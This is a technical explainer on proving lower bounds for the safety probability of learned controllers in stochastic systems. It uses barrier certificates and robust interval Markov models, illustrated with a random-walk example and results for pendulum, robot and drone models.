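# Certifying the safety probability of learned controllers: barrier certificates, robust Markov models and direct estimation from data

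## What a safety certificate claims

A safety certificate for a learned controller gives a proved lower bound on the probability that a system stays out of danger while that controller steers it. The controller is typically a neural network that takes the current condition of a machine, such as a drone, a robot arm or a home heating system, and returns the next action. Engineers train it by trial and error against a reward, or on recordings of a human operator. Chance affects all of these machines, through wind, sensor noise or somebody leaving a door open, so a promise that nothing will ever go wrong is usually false. An engineer can sometimes prove a weaker statement, for instance that the system stays safe over the next 200 steps with probability at least 0.98. The certificate consists of that number, the argument behind it and the assumptions the argument needs.

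The subject combines control theory, formal verification (the branch of computer science that proves systems correct) and, increasingly, statistics. In 2008 Abate, Prandini and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, treated safety over a fixed number of steps as a probability rather than a yes-or-no question, and showed how to compute it backward in time. Much of the later work on certificates in effect approximates that computation, which is harder with neural controllers. Most tools for verifying neural networks examine how a network's output responds to its input, but Casablanca, Schön and colleagues observe in *LUCID* (2025) that no tool can turn those results into a safety claim for the entire system. Small errors can accumulate over fifty steps and lead the system into a wall, even if the network responds sensibly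 to every input.

### The closed loop

Time runs in steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ The state $x_t$ is a list of numbers that describes the system at step $t$; for a drone it might hold position and velocity. The controller $\pi$ picks the action $\pi(x_t)$, and the next state follows from the state, the action and a noise term $w_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t), w_t).$$

The noise is drawn independently at each step from the same distribution. Once training ends and the controller is fixed, the controller determines each action. The system and controller then form a single process, the closed loop, in which the next state depends only on the present state and chance.

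*Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) treats two networks, one that predicts how a system moves and another that controls it, as one large network that maps the present state to the next. The randomness comes from Gaussian noise added to this network's output, so the next state is normally distributed around that output.

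The transition kernel gives the probability distribution of the next state for each present state. A kernel and a starting state determine the probability of every possible run, however long, provided that the state has the Markov property, which means that the past adds no information about the future once the present state is known. Whether this property holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. Abate and colleagues use the example of a house with several rooms and at most one heater on at a time. Their state contains the temperature of each room and which heater is running. The temperatures alone would not be enough, because the next temperature of a room at 19 degrees also depends on whether its heater is on.

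### The safety probability and an example

Someone now has to mark out the safe set $S$, the states that count as acceptable, and choose a horizon $T$, the number of steps for which the claim is to hold. The safety probability from a starting state $x$ is

$$p_T(x) = \Pr(x_t \in S \text{ for every } t = 0, 1, \ldots, T \mid x_0 = x).$$

A run is safe only if the system stays in the safe set at every step. A car that leaves the road has failed, even if it later returns. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) models this by sending any run that leaves the safe set to a termination state, where it stays.

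Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, compare methods on a simple example. The state is a single number $x$ that changes at each step by an independent Gaussian amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The safe set is the interval $[-1, 1]$, the initial state is in $[-0.25, 0.25]$, and the horizon is $T = 10$. The example has no controller, but this does not matter because a controller would become part of the closed-loop dynamics. The true safety probability from the worst starting state is 0.9884.

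A rough calculation supports that figure. The worst starting points are the ends of the starting interval, 0.25 and −0.25, which are 0.75 from the nearer limit. Ten steps have a combined standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, so a walk must move at least about 2.4 standard deviations to end beyond that limit. This happens in roughly 0.9 per cent of runs. The failure probability is slightly higher, 1.16 per cent, because some runs cross a limit but return by step 10.

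### Computing failure backward

The exact answer comes from a dynamic programming recursion, a calculation that begins at the last step and works toward the first. It is convenient to track failure instead of safety. Let $V_t(x)$ be the probability that a system in state $x$ at step $t$ is unsafe then or at any later step up to $T$. At step $T$ nothing further can happen, so $V_T(x)$ is 1 on unsafe states and 0 on safe ones. For each earlier step, $t = T-1, \ldots, 0$,

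$$V_t(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \notin S, \\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,V_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x\,] & \text{if } x \in S, \end{cases}$$

and the safety probability is $p_T(x) = 1 - V_0(x)$.

In the second line, the chance of failing from the current state is the average chance of failing from the next state, taken over all possible next states. Jang and colleagues derive the equivalent recursion for safety from the law of total probability, which lets them split the probability by next state, and the Markov property, which lets them use the same function $V_{t+1}$ however the system reached that state. Without the Markov property, the chance of failing from a state would also depend on the history, and one number per state would not be enough.

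In the small example, suppose the walk is at 0.9 with one step to go. It fails if the last step moves it up by more than one standard deviation, so $V_9(0.9)$ is about 0.16. With two steps to go, $V_8(0.9)$ is the average of $V_9$ over the possible next positions, counting any position beyond a limit as 1, which is about 0.29. Eight more rounds of averaging give $V_0$, and $V_0(0.25)$ is the 1.16 per cent above.

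If the system had a thousand possible states, each $V_t$ would be a table of a thousand entries, and a computer could quickly fill in all ten tables by taking weighted sums of the entries in $V_{t+1}$. A continuous state has uncountably many values, and the recursion requires an expectation at each of them. In the example, $V_9$ still has a formula in terms of the normal distribution, but $V_8$ is an integral of that formula against a Gaussian, cut off at the limits, and each further step adds another nested integral. In one dimension, a fine grid gives a very close approximation, but this is not yet a proof, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A neural network inside the expectation makes the problem harder because it is generally a non-convex function of the state, so even finding the worst point in a small region can be a hard optimisation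 problem.

Certificates therefore work with bounds. Subtracting a proven upper bound on $V_0$ from 1 gives a lower bound on the safety probability. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) treats both safety and "reach-avoid" tasks, in which the system must also reach a goal. The recursion for reach-avoid tasks tracks success, so a lower bound on the probability of success requires a lower bound on the recursion instead of an upper bound.

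A certificate is sound if its stated bound is no higher than the true safety probability. In the example, a bound of 0.98 is sound but 0.99 is not, although it exceeds the true probability by less than 0.002. A bound of 0 is sound for every system, but a bound at or near zero is called vacuous because it is true but useless. Soundness is therefore a minimum requirement and doesn't measure how close a method's bound is to the true probability.

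A safety certificate also ties its bound to a particular closed loop. In *The Treachery of Certificates*, Neustroev (2026) stresses that a certificate is a function one can write down, while the proof relies on a random process. The same function may prove a great deal about one process and nothing about another. If engineers retrain the controller, the transition kernel changes and they have to check the proof again, even if the function stays the same.

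### What has to be fixed before the number means anything

A claim such as "safe with probability 0.98" must first specify a time horizon $T$, because the safety probability can only fall or stay level as $T$ grows. Over an infinite horizon, it often falls to zero. Laurenti and Lahijanian distinguish two cases. If the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves once inside, the long-run safety probability is the chance of reaching that region safely. Otherwise, it is zero. Gaussian noise added to the state puts a system in the second case, since a large enough shock is always possible and will eventually occur given unlimited time. The example walk has a 98.84 per cent chance of staying safe for ten steps, but it is certain to fail eventually.

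A horizon in steps also covers only the moments at which the steps occur, though most people would take the claim to cover the time between them too. Suppose the walk were a continuous motion with the same spread, observed at ten moments. About 1.8 per cent of the paths from 0.25 would touch a limit at some point, compared with the 1.16 per cent that are outside the limits at one or more of the ten observations. The difference may be negligible for a robot with a fast control loop.

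The safe set expresses in mathematical form a human judgement about which states are safe. Because it is a set of states, it cannot account for a hazard that no state variable records, and the proof does not cover that hazard, however tight the bound. The safe set can change during a run, which lets Abate and colleagues treat bringing a temperature into a target range as a safety problem.

A certificate's claim also depends on how it treats the starting state. Laurenti and Lahijanian define safety by the worst starting state in the permitted set, and Casablanca and colleagues also aim at a lower bound that holds for all starting states at once. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) instead offers an average guarantee. It covers one future run of a neural controller, with the starting state and disturbances both random, so it can hold even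 if a few starting states are much less safe than the rest. In the example, a walk that starts at 0 fails in only about 0.2 per cent of runs. If starts are spread evenly over $[-0.25, 0.25]$, the average safety probability is about 0.995, so a certificate of 0.99 for the same system is true as an average, although it was unsound as a worst-case claim.

When a method computes its bound from a random sample, the certificate involves a second probability, called confidence. This is the probability, over the random draw of the data, that the resulting certificate is sound. An unlucky sample can produce a bound that is too high, and later mathematics cannot correct it, so the method can only limit how often this happens. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) handles the two probabilities in separate steps. Its proof first shows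 that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the sample, the system remains in the safe set for one more step with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ from every safe state. It then assumes that this one-step guarantee holds for the sample drawn, and reasons about whole runs under that assumption. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where $\delta$ corresponds to "probably" and $\epsilon$ to "approximately".

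A bound of 0.98 with confidence 0.99 means that if a hundred teams each gathered their own data and applied the method, we would expect at most about one to get a false certificate, and that team would not know it. The true safety probability of its controller might be 0.979 or far lower, because the confidence level limits how often the bound is wrong, not by how much.

### Chance and ignorance

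*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a drone flying in gusty wind to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Weather records can supply a probability distribution for the wind. The drone's mass is known to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, but there may be no information about which values in that range are more likely. The mass stays the same from step to step, but the engineer does not know its value.

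Chance in the system is called aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance about the system is called epistemic uncertainty. Badings and colleagues compute a bound that averages over the wind but has to hold for every mass in the interval. They also assume that the distribution of the noise is unknown and learn about it from samples, so their final statement carries a confidence level. One claim can therefore combine an average over chance, a worst case over unknown parameters and a confidence level, and a reader who sees only "probability 0.9" cannot tell which of these went into it.

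The difference shows up in the random walk when its step size is uncertain. The walk from 0.25 fails in roughly 0.5 per cent of runs if the standard deviation of its steps is 0.09, and in roughly 2 per cent if it is 0.11. An engineer who knows only that the standard deviation lies between these values cannot soundly claim a safety probability above about 0.98. Averaging over the interval would give a higher figure, but it would require assuming how likely each step size is, and the figure would be too high if the true value were 0.11. More measurements can narrow the interval but cannot reduce the randomness of the steps. The walk still fails in 1.16 per cent of runs when its step size is known exactly.

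The same caution applies to a learned model of the dynamics. Mazouz and colleagues bound the safety probability of a closed loop, assuming that its motion is the network's prediction plus Gaussian noise. If the real machine moves differently, its safety probability may be lower than the bound, even though the theorem is still correct.

### Three ways to a bound

A barrier certificate replaces the recursion with a single non-negative function of the state. The function is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and its expected increase in one step stays below a known constant. In its classical form, the method needs a model of the dynamics to bound that expected increase at every safe state. A robust Markov model divides the safe set into finitely many cells, bounds the probabilities of moving between them, and runs the recursion with the worst probabilities those bounds allow. It also needs a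 model, at least of how the state moves in one step. A direct estimator estimates the probability of a safe run without the recursion, using full runs of the closed loop from start to horizon, each labelled safe or unsafe.

Barrier certificates and robust Markov models can both be built from one-step data when no model of the system is available. Casablanca and colleagues build a barrier certificate this way from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. The transitions need not join up into runs. The method has to infer the expected next value of a function at states that nobody sampled, which requires further assumptions, including some about the smoothness of the dynamics.

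Certifying a controller from whole runs requires less modelling. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) certifies a closed loop from complete episodes, and its theorem makes no assumption about the model. It fixes the acceptable risk, the confidence and the number of episodes before any certification data are collected. One limitation of using whole runs concerns the starting states. Casablanca and colleagues reject plain Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats runs and counts the failures, because each count applies to a fixed starting state and they want a bound for a continuous set of them. Although ten thousand simulated walks from 0 would provide a good deal of information about the walk from 0, they would not by themselves establish anything certain about the walk from 0.25.

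## Proving a bound with a barrier certificate

A barrier certificate uses one function $B$ at every step, whereas the recursion's $V_t$ changes with $t$. If $B$ satisfies four inequalities, each involving at most one step of the system, they bound the safety probability over a whole run.

*Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a 1967 report by Harold Kushner on the stability of stochastic systems. In 2007 Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas built on it to bound the probability that a continuous-time system reaches an unsafe set, without computing which states the system can reach. Later work in discrete time, including a 2021 paper by Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, let the barrier function rise a little at each step, with a bound that covers only a finite number of steps. This is now the usual version.

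### The four conditions

Suppose an engineer knows the transition kernel of the closed loop. The function $B$ must satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
B(x) &\ge 0 && \text{for every state } x,\\
B(x) &\ge 1 && \text{for every unsafe state } x,\\
B(x) &\le \eta && \text{for every starting state } x,\\
\mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] &\le B(x) + \beta && \text{for every safe state } x,
\end{aligned}$$

where $\eta$ and $\beta$ are non-negative constants. The safety probability from every starting state is then at least

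$$1 - (\eta + \beta T).$$

$B$ is like a height, with all the unsafe states at height 1 or above. Runs start no higher than $\eta$, and each step raises the height by at most $\beta$ on average. The controller affects only the limit on the average increase, because it helps determine the next state.

For the random walk between −1 and 1, the function $B(x) = x^2$ works as a barrier certificate. It is never negative and is at least 1 outside the limits. On the starting interval it is at most $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. A step $w$ turns $x^2$ into $x^2 + 2xw + w^2$, where the middle term averages to zero and the last to 0.01, so $\beta = 0.01$. The probability of staying safe over ten steps is therefore at least $1 - (0.0625 + 0.1) = 0.8375$. This bound is loose, since it limits the failure rate only to 16 per cent when the real rate is 1.16 per cent, but the proof takes a few lines of algebra and covers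 every starting state.

### Why the bound holds

There are two standard proofs. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, and Laurenti and Lahijanian work backward through the recursion. They show by induction that, at every step and every state,

$$V_t(x) \le B(x) + (T - t)\beta.$$

At the last step, $V_T$ is 1 on unsafe states and 0 on safe ones, and $B$ is at least that large everywhere. Now suppose the inequality holds at step $t+1$. On an unsafe state, $V_t(x)$ is 1 and $B(x)$ is already at least 1. On a safe state,

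$$\begin{aligned}
V_t(x) &= \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] \\
&\le \mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] + (T - t - 1)\beta \\
&\le B(x) + \beta + (T - t - 1)\beta = B(x) + (T - t)\beta.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the inequality at step $t+1$, and the third uses the limit on the expected increase in $B$. At $t = 0$, the failure probability from a starting state $x$ is therefore at most $B(x) + \beta T \le \eta + \beta T$.

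The older proof works forward in time and does not need the recursion. It uses supermartingales, which are random quantities whose expected next value, given everything so far, never exceeds their present value. The usual example is a gambler's fortune in a casino. A gambler who starts with 16 pence and can't go into debt has at most a 16 per cent chance of ever reaching a pound. If the chance were higher, the gambler could come out ahead on average by stopping at a pound. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) builds its certificates on the general form of this bound.

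The values of $B$ along a run are not quite a supermartingale, because they may rise by $\beta$ per step. Adding an allowance for the steps still to come repairs this:

$$M_t = B(x_t) + (T - t)\beta.$$

While the run is safe, $B$ rises by at most $\beta$ in expectation and the allowance shrinks by exactly $\beta$, so $M_t$ does not rise in expectation. We freeze $M_t$ at the first unsafe state, where it is at least 1. The probability that it reaches 1 by step $T$ is at most its starting value, which is again at most $\eta + \beta T$. Both proofs rely on the Markov property, because the bound on the expected rise depends only on the present state.

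### Finding the function

The most common way to find a good $B$ is to search only among polynomials and replace the condition "non-negative" with a stronger one that a computer can handle, "is a sum of squares". A polynomial is a sum of squares if it equals $q_1^2 + \cdots + q_m^2$ for some polynomials $q_1, \ldots, q_m$, so it is never negative. Deciding whether a polynomial is non-negative is hard in general, but the search for a sum of squares is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem with efficient solvers.

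Three of the four conditions apply only to part of the state space, and multipliers encode this restriction. To show that a polynomial $p$ is non-negative wherever another polynomial $h$ is, it is enough to find a sum of squares $\lambda$ for which $p - \lambda h$ is also a sum of squares. In the random walk, $h(x) = x^2 - 1$ is positive exactly on the unsafe states, and $p(x) = B(x) - 1 = x^2 - 1$ has to be non-negative there. Taking $\lambda = 1$ gives $p - \lambda h = 0$, which is a sum of squares.

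The expectation is easy to compute if the dynamics are polynomial. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $w^2$ is $\sigma^2$ and the mean of $w^4$ is $3\sigma^4$, so the expected next value of $B$ is again a polynomial in $x$. Its coefficients depend linearly on those of $B$, so the solver can minimize $\eta + \beta T$ over $B$, the multipliers, $\eta$ and $\beta$ together. The degree has to be at least 2 because a linear function that isn't constant is negative somewhere, as Mazouz and colleagues point out. The computation grows quickly with the degree, since a polynomial in six variables has 210 coefficients at degree 4 and 18,564 at degree 12.

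A piecewise barrier is simpler in form. In the piecewise constant version, the engineer splits the safe set into cells, gives each cell $i$ a constant value $b_i$ and sets $B$ to 1 on unsafe states. The expected next value of $B$ is then just a weighted sum,

$$\sum_j b_j \Pr(\text{next state in cell } j) + \Pr(\text{next state unsafe}),$$

so nobody has to push a complicated function through the dynamics. The weights vary with the position inside the present cell, so the method computes a lower and an upper limit for each and plans for the worst combination. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* gives three ways to find the best constants. One is a single linear program, whose size grows with the square of the number of cells. Another goes back and forth between choosing the constants and looking for a combination of weights that breaks the resulting bound. Gradient descent copes with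 the largest problems, although it can stop slightly short of the best answer. The paper also includes a proof that, as the cells shrink, the best piecewise constant barrier does at least as well as the best continuous one.

The function $B$ can also be a neural network. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) trains one with a loss that penalises violations of the sign conditions and includes an estimate of $\eta + \beta T$. The loss uses the worst value of the network in a small box around each sampled state. Training does not prove that the conditions hold, because the boxes need not cover the state space and the loss estimates the expectation from a sample of noise values. A separate step must verify the conditions for every state.

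Chatterjee and colleagues alternate between training and verification in a loop. The verifier checks a grid of states, and any state that violates a condition goes back into the training set. To cover the states between grid points, they impose a stricter condition at each grid point, where the expected value of $B$ must fall by at least $\tau K$. Here $\tau$ is the grid spacing, and $K$ depends on how fast the dynamics, the controller and the barrier can change with the state. They can also train the controller in the same loop to make it easier to certify. The loop isn't guaranteed to end, and in practice it runs until a candidate passes or time runs out. Because their barriers allow no expected rise, the bound holds over unlimited time. A system with Gaussian shocks and a bounded safe set eventually fails, so it can only have a vacuous certificate of this kind.

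### Barriers for the random walk

Laurenti and Lahijanian computed several barrier certificates for the walk over ten steps, all for the starting interval $[-0.25, 0.25]$.

| Barrier function | Certified safety probability |
|---|---|
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 0.001 |
| Polynomial of degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| Polynomial of degree 8 | 0.8379 |
| Polynomial of degree 12 | 0.8386 |
| Polynomial of degree 16 | 0.8386 |
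| Neural network, two hidden layers of 32 neurons | 0.802 |
| Indicator function of the unsafe set | 0 |
| True safety probability | 0.9884 |

The function $x^2$ has degree 2 and certifies 0.8375, far above the published 0.001 for that degree and slightly above the published value for degree 4. The low-degree figures in the table therefore show what a particular solver set-up returned, not the best bound each degree can achieve. The neural network's figure is probably not its best either. The network is flexible enough to imitate $x^2$ closely, but either training did not find a function that good or the verification step weakened the bound.

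The indicator function, which is 1 on unsafe states and 0 on safe ones, gives a vacuous bound when used as the barrier. It equals $V_T$ exactly and makes $\eta$ zero, but its $\beta$ is too large. A walk at the very edge of the safe set has a one in two chance of being outside after the next step, so $\beta$ is 0.5 and the bound is $1 - (0 + 0.5 \times 10) = -4$, which is no better than 0. From 0.25, where the walk may start, the chance of leaving in one step is only around 3 in $10^{14}$. But $\beta$ has to cover the worst safe state, and it is added at every step as though the walk were always in that state. A barrier equal to 1 everywhere has $\beta = 0$ but $\eta = 1$, which also gives a vacuous bound. A useful barrier has to rise gradually from the starting states to the unsafe ones.

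Raising the degree soon stops helping because a barrier with a better shape still has a constant $\beta$. The supermartingale proof also holds if an observer watches the walk and decides when to stop, provided that the average stopping time is at most ten steps. So $\eta + \beta T$ must be at least the probability of crossing a limit under the worst such stopping rule. Suppose the observer stops a walk from 0.25 as soon as it drops below about 0.19, and otherwise lets it run until it crosses a limit. Most of these runs end almost immediately and a few last a long time, with an average of ten steps, and about 13 per cent cross a limit. Therefore, no barrier with a constant $\beta$ can certify a safety probability above about 0.87 here, whatever its degree.

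Polynomials fall slightly short of that. They keep growing beyond the limits, where a value of 1 would be enough, which increases the expected rise for states close to the edge. They also can't be flat in the middle and curved elsewhere. A function that is zero between −0.12 and 0.12 and equals $((|x| - 0.12)/0.88)^2$ outside that interval certifies 0.849, more than the degree-16 polynomial does.

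Changing the condition on the expected rise brings a larger gain than changing the shape. Chen and colleagues work with the more general inequality

$$\mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] \le \frac{B(x)}{\alpha} + \beta,$$

which bounds the failure probability by

$$\alpha^{-T} B(x) + \beta\,(1 + \alpha^{-1} + \cdots + \alpha^{-(T-1)}).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the earlier bound. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the permitted rise is proportional to $B$, so it is tiny in the middle of the safe set and large near the edge. For the walk, one possible barrier is $B(x) = \cosh(7.6x)/\cosh(7.6)$, where $\cosh y = (e^y + e^{-y})/2$. Each Gaussian step multiplies the expected value of $B$ by about 1.335 wherever the walk is, so $\beta$ can be zero. The value of $B$ at 0.25 is 0.0034, and multiplying it by 1.335 ten times gives 0.0614. This certifies a safety probability of at least 0.938, well above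 the 0.87 ceiling for a constant $\beta$. A barrier that also changes over time can tighten the bound further.

Earlier versions of this general inequality restricted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that the induction would hold on unsafe states. Chen and colleagues noticed that the relevant quantity only rises or only falls over time, so it is enough to check it at the first and last steps. On a system that multiplies its state at each step by a random factor between −1.5 and 0.5, their relaxed conditions gave tighter bounds than the older martingale conditions. On a 20-step version of the random walk, the bounds were the same as before.

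### A neural network in the loop

The sum-of-squares method doesn't directly handle learned controllers. If the next state is $f(x) + w$ and $f$ contains a neural network, the expected next value of $B$ is no longer a polynomial in $x$, as the method requires. Mazouz and colleagues replaced the network with linear bounds, each valid in a small region.

They begin by splitting the safe set into cells. On each cell, a standard tool for analysing neural networks computes two linear functions that enclose the network's output:

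$$\underline{A}x + \underline{b} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \overline{A}x + \overline{b}.$$

To do this, it works through the network one layer at a time. A common type of neuron outputs $\max(0, z)$, and if its input $z$ lies between −1 and 1, the output lies between 0 and the line $(z + 1)/2$. Combining such lines across the layers gives bounds on the whole network. Smaller cells tighten the bounds by narrowing the input ranges, while each extra layer loosens them somewhat.

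The next move is to forget the network. Its output becomes a free variable $y$ that can take any value between the two linear functions, and the condition on $B$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[B(y + w)] \le B(x) + \beta$$

for every $x$ in the cell and every permitted $y$. With $B$ a polynomial and $w$ Gaussian, the left side is a polynomial in $y$, so the sum-of-squares method applies again. A single $\beta$ has to work for all the cells, which means that the worst cell determines it.

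A made-up one-dimensional example shows why the bounds should depend on $x$. The cell runs from 0.5 to 0.6, the network's output $y$ lies within 0.01 of $0.9x$, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and $B(x) = x^2$. The expected next value of $B$ is $y^2 + 0.01$, and $y$ is at most $0.9x + 0.01$. With these linear bounds, the worst state in the cell is 0.5, and even there $B$ falls by about 0.028 in expectation. If a plain interval is used instead, the output lies between 0.44 and 0.55 over the whole cell, so the worst case pairs the state 0.5 with the output 0.55, which the network never produces from that state. $B$ then rises by 0.0625 in expectation, which over ten steps would lower the certified safety probability by 0.625. Experiments by Mazouz and colleagues show the same effect. For a pendulum model with one hidden layer and 120 cells, plain intervals gave a certified probability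 of 0.468 and linear bounds gave 0.995.

When $B$ is itself a neural network, its expected value has no convenient formula even if the dynamics are simple. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore divide both the states and the possible noise values into cells. For each pair of state and noise cells, they find a linear function of $x$ and $w$ that lies above $B(f(x) + w)$. Averaging this function over the noise cell requires only the cell's probability and the mean of the noise within it, both of which have formulas for common distributions. Summing the results over all noise cells gives a linear upper bound on the expected next value of $B$. Subtracting a linear lower bound on $B(x)$ leaves a linear function whose maximum on each state cell is easy to find, and the largest of these maxima is a valid $\beta$. To reduce computation, the verifier starts with large cells, splits them and discards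 those that can no longer affect the result.

### Certified systems

Mazouz and colleagues trained ten networks to reproduce the closed-loop motion of simulated machines under expert or learned controllers, then searched for barriers of degree 4. The table gives the certified probability for some of these networks at the finest division into cells they tried.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Certified probability |
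|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 0.995 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 0.492 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 1 × 128 | 0.599 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 2 × 128 | 0.331 |
| Husky wheeled robot | 4 | 1 × 256 | 0.539 |
| Husky wheeled robot | 4 | 2 × 256 | 0.384 |
| Husky wheeled robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 0 |
| Two-link arm | 6 | 1 × 512 | 0.088 |

Much of the shortfall seems to come from loose bounds rather than dangerous controllers. For the same five-layer pendulum, the certified probability rose from 0.124 with 480 cells to 0.492 with 1,920. It is less clear what horizon these probabilities cover. In most of the published results, $\beta$ and the certified probability add up to a little under 1, so either the bounds cover a single step or the listed $\beta$ already includes the multiplication by the horizon. If the bounds cover a single step, the results are considerably weaker than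 they appear.

Mazouz and colleagues also tried to raise low safety bounds by adding a control input in each cell where $B$ rose too much. The input pushed the next state toward the minimum of $B$. For a two-layer pendulum model with 480 cells, fewer than a quarter of the cells needed it. With linear bounds and fine enough cells, the safety bound reached 0.95 for every system that had fallen short, including the five-variable robot, whose bound had been 0.

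Mathiesen and colleagues tested neural barriers on three systems over ten steps, none of which had a neural controller. For a linear system with two variables, the neural barrier certified a safety probability of at least 0.99997, and a polynomial of degree 15 certified 0.9998 in minutes instead of hours. For a two-variable system with cubic dynamics and an unsafe set in two pieces, the neural barrier certified 0.992 and the best polynomial 0.681. For a simple car model with three variables, the neural barrier certified 0.870, while the polynomial method returned 0 or ran out of memory.

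The car result is good evidence that the method can handle such a system, but also that its bound can be loose. The car moves 0.1 units per step, starts 0.95 units from the nearest limit and spends its first step moving parallel to that limit. Only its heading is subject to noise, so it can't reach a limit within ten steps, and its true safety probability is 1. The certificates also have a gap, because Mathiesen and colleagues set $B$ to zero outside the bounded region they model. The bound therefore doesn't count a run as unsafe if it leaves this region without first entering the unsafe set.

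Piecewise constant barriers later made the search faster and extended it to more variables. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* tests them, again over ten steps, on systems that include a two-variable linear one with two small obstacles inside the safe set, one of them very close to the starting states. A polynomial barrier has to reach 1 on each obstacle and can't fall quickly enough around it, so a polynomial of degree 30 certified a safety probability of only at least 0.075. A neural barrier certified 0.93 in an hour. A piecewise constant barrier, which sets $B$ to 1 only on the cells that touch an obstacle, certified the same bound in 69 seconds. For a six-variable model of a quadrotor drone with two obstacles, the piecewise constant barrier certified 0.900 and the polynomials certified 0.

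The largest system in those experiments was a quadrotor model with eight variables. After about eleven hours of computation on 128,000 cells, the certified safety probability was 0.56, while the true probability, estimated from simulations, was about 0.95. The quadrotor models are linear, and the only neural network model in the comparison was of a pendulum with two variables. For that pendulum, polynomial, neural and piecewise constant barriers all certified a probability of at least 0.999, but for a smaller set of starting states than in 2022.

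## Proving a bound with a robust Markov model

A barrier certificate with a constant $\beta$ allows for the same rise at every step, even when the system is far from danger. A robust Markov model avoids this by returning to the recursion for $V_t$. It keeps one failure bound for each cell of the safe set and recomputes all the bounds at every step.

### From cells to intervals

Suppose an engineer splits the safe set into cells $X_1, \ldots, X_n$, usually equal boxes, and treats the unsafe states as one more cell. The probability of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the system is, so there is no single transition probability for each pair of cells. For example, the random walk can be split into cells of width 0.1, which is also the standard deviation of one step. From the cell between 0.2 and 0.3, the chance of landing in the next cell outward is 0.136 if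 the walk is at 0.2 and 0.341 if it is at 0.3.

One approach is to pick a representative point in each cell and use the probabilities from that point. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes this construction, which produces an ordinary finite Markov model. The engineer must then bound the error separately, and Laurenti and Lahijanian note that this error generally grows linearly with the number of steps.

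The other way is to keep both ends of the range. For each pair of cells, the engineer computes

$$\underline{p}_{ij} = \min_{x \in X_i} \Pr(x_{t+1} \in X_j \mid x_t = x), \qquad \overline{p}_{ij} = \max_{x \in X_i} \Pr(x_{t+1} \in X_j \mid x_t = x),$$

or a slightly wider interval if the exact values are out of reach. The result is an interval Markov chain. If each cell also offers a choice of actions, with its own intervals for each action, the model is an interval Markov decision process. Badings (2025), in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, treats both as special cases of robust Markov models, in which each cell comes with a set of possible distributions over the next cell.

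For the random walk, the intervals follow from the normal distribution. They are harder to compute for nonlinear dynamics, especially if the noise isn't simply added to the state. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) divide the noise values into slices of known probability. For each state cell and noise slice, they compute a region that contains every possible next state. The total probability of the slices whose region lies entirely inside $X_j$ is a lower bound on the probability of moving to $X_j$, and the total for the slices whose region touches $X_j$ is an upper bound. If the dynamics are unknown, the intervals can come from data, but then they hold only with a stated confidence.

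### The worst-case update

Let $u_t(i)$ be the failure bound for cell $i$ at step $t$. At the horizon, $u_T$ is 1 for the unsafe cell and 0 for the others. The unsafe cell keeps the value 1 throughout. For every safe cell, the recursion works backward with

$$u_t(i) = \max_p \sum_j p_j\, u_{t+1}(j),$$

where the maximum runs over all lists of probabilities $p_j$ that add up to 1 and satisfy $\underline{p}_{ij} \le p_j \le \overline{p}_{ij}$.

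This is a linear program, but Givan, Leach and Dean published a shortcut for solving it in 2000. The method first assigns every next cell its lower probability limit. It then distributes the remaining probability in descending order of failure value, filling each cell to its upper limit before moving to the next.

Here is one update with three possible next cells.

| Next cell | Failure value | Interval | Worst-case probability | Contribution |
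|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1 | [0, 0.02] | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Edge | 0.2 | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| Centre | 0.05 | [0.6, 0.9] | 0.68 | 0.034 |
| Total | | | 1 | 0.114 |

The lower limits add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to assign. We assign 0.02 of this to the unsafe cell, 0.2 to the edge and the remaining 0.08 to the centre. The new failure bound is 0.114. Using all three upper limits would have given 0.125, but those probabilities add up to 1.22, so no system could have them.

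In the random walk, the worst-case probabilities for the cell between 0.2 and 0.3 are exactly those of a walk at 0.3, the edge nearer to the limit. The same is true of the other cells, apart from a small difference in the two that meet at zero. The bound therefore describes a walk that is moved to the outer edge of its cell before every step.

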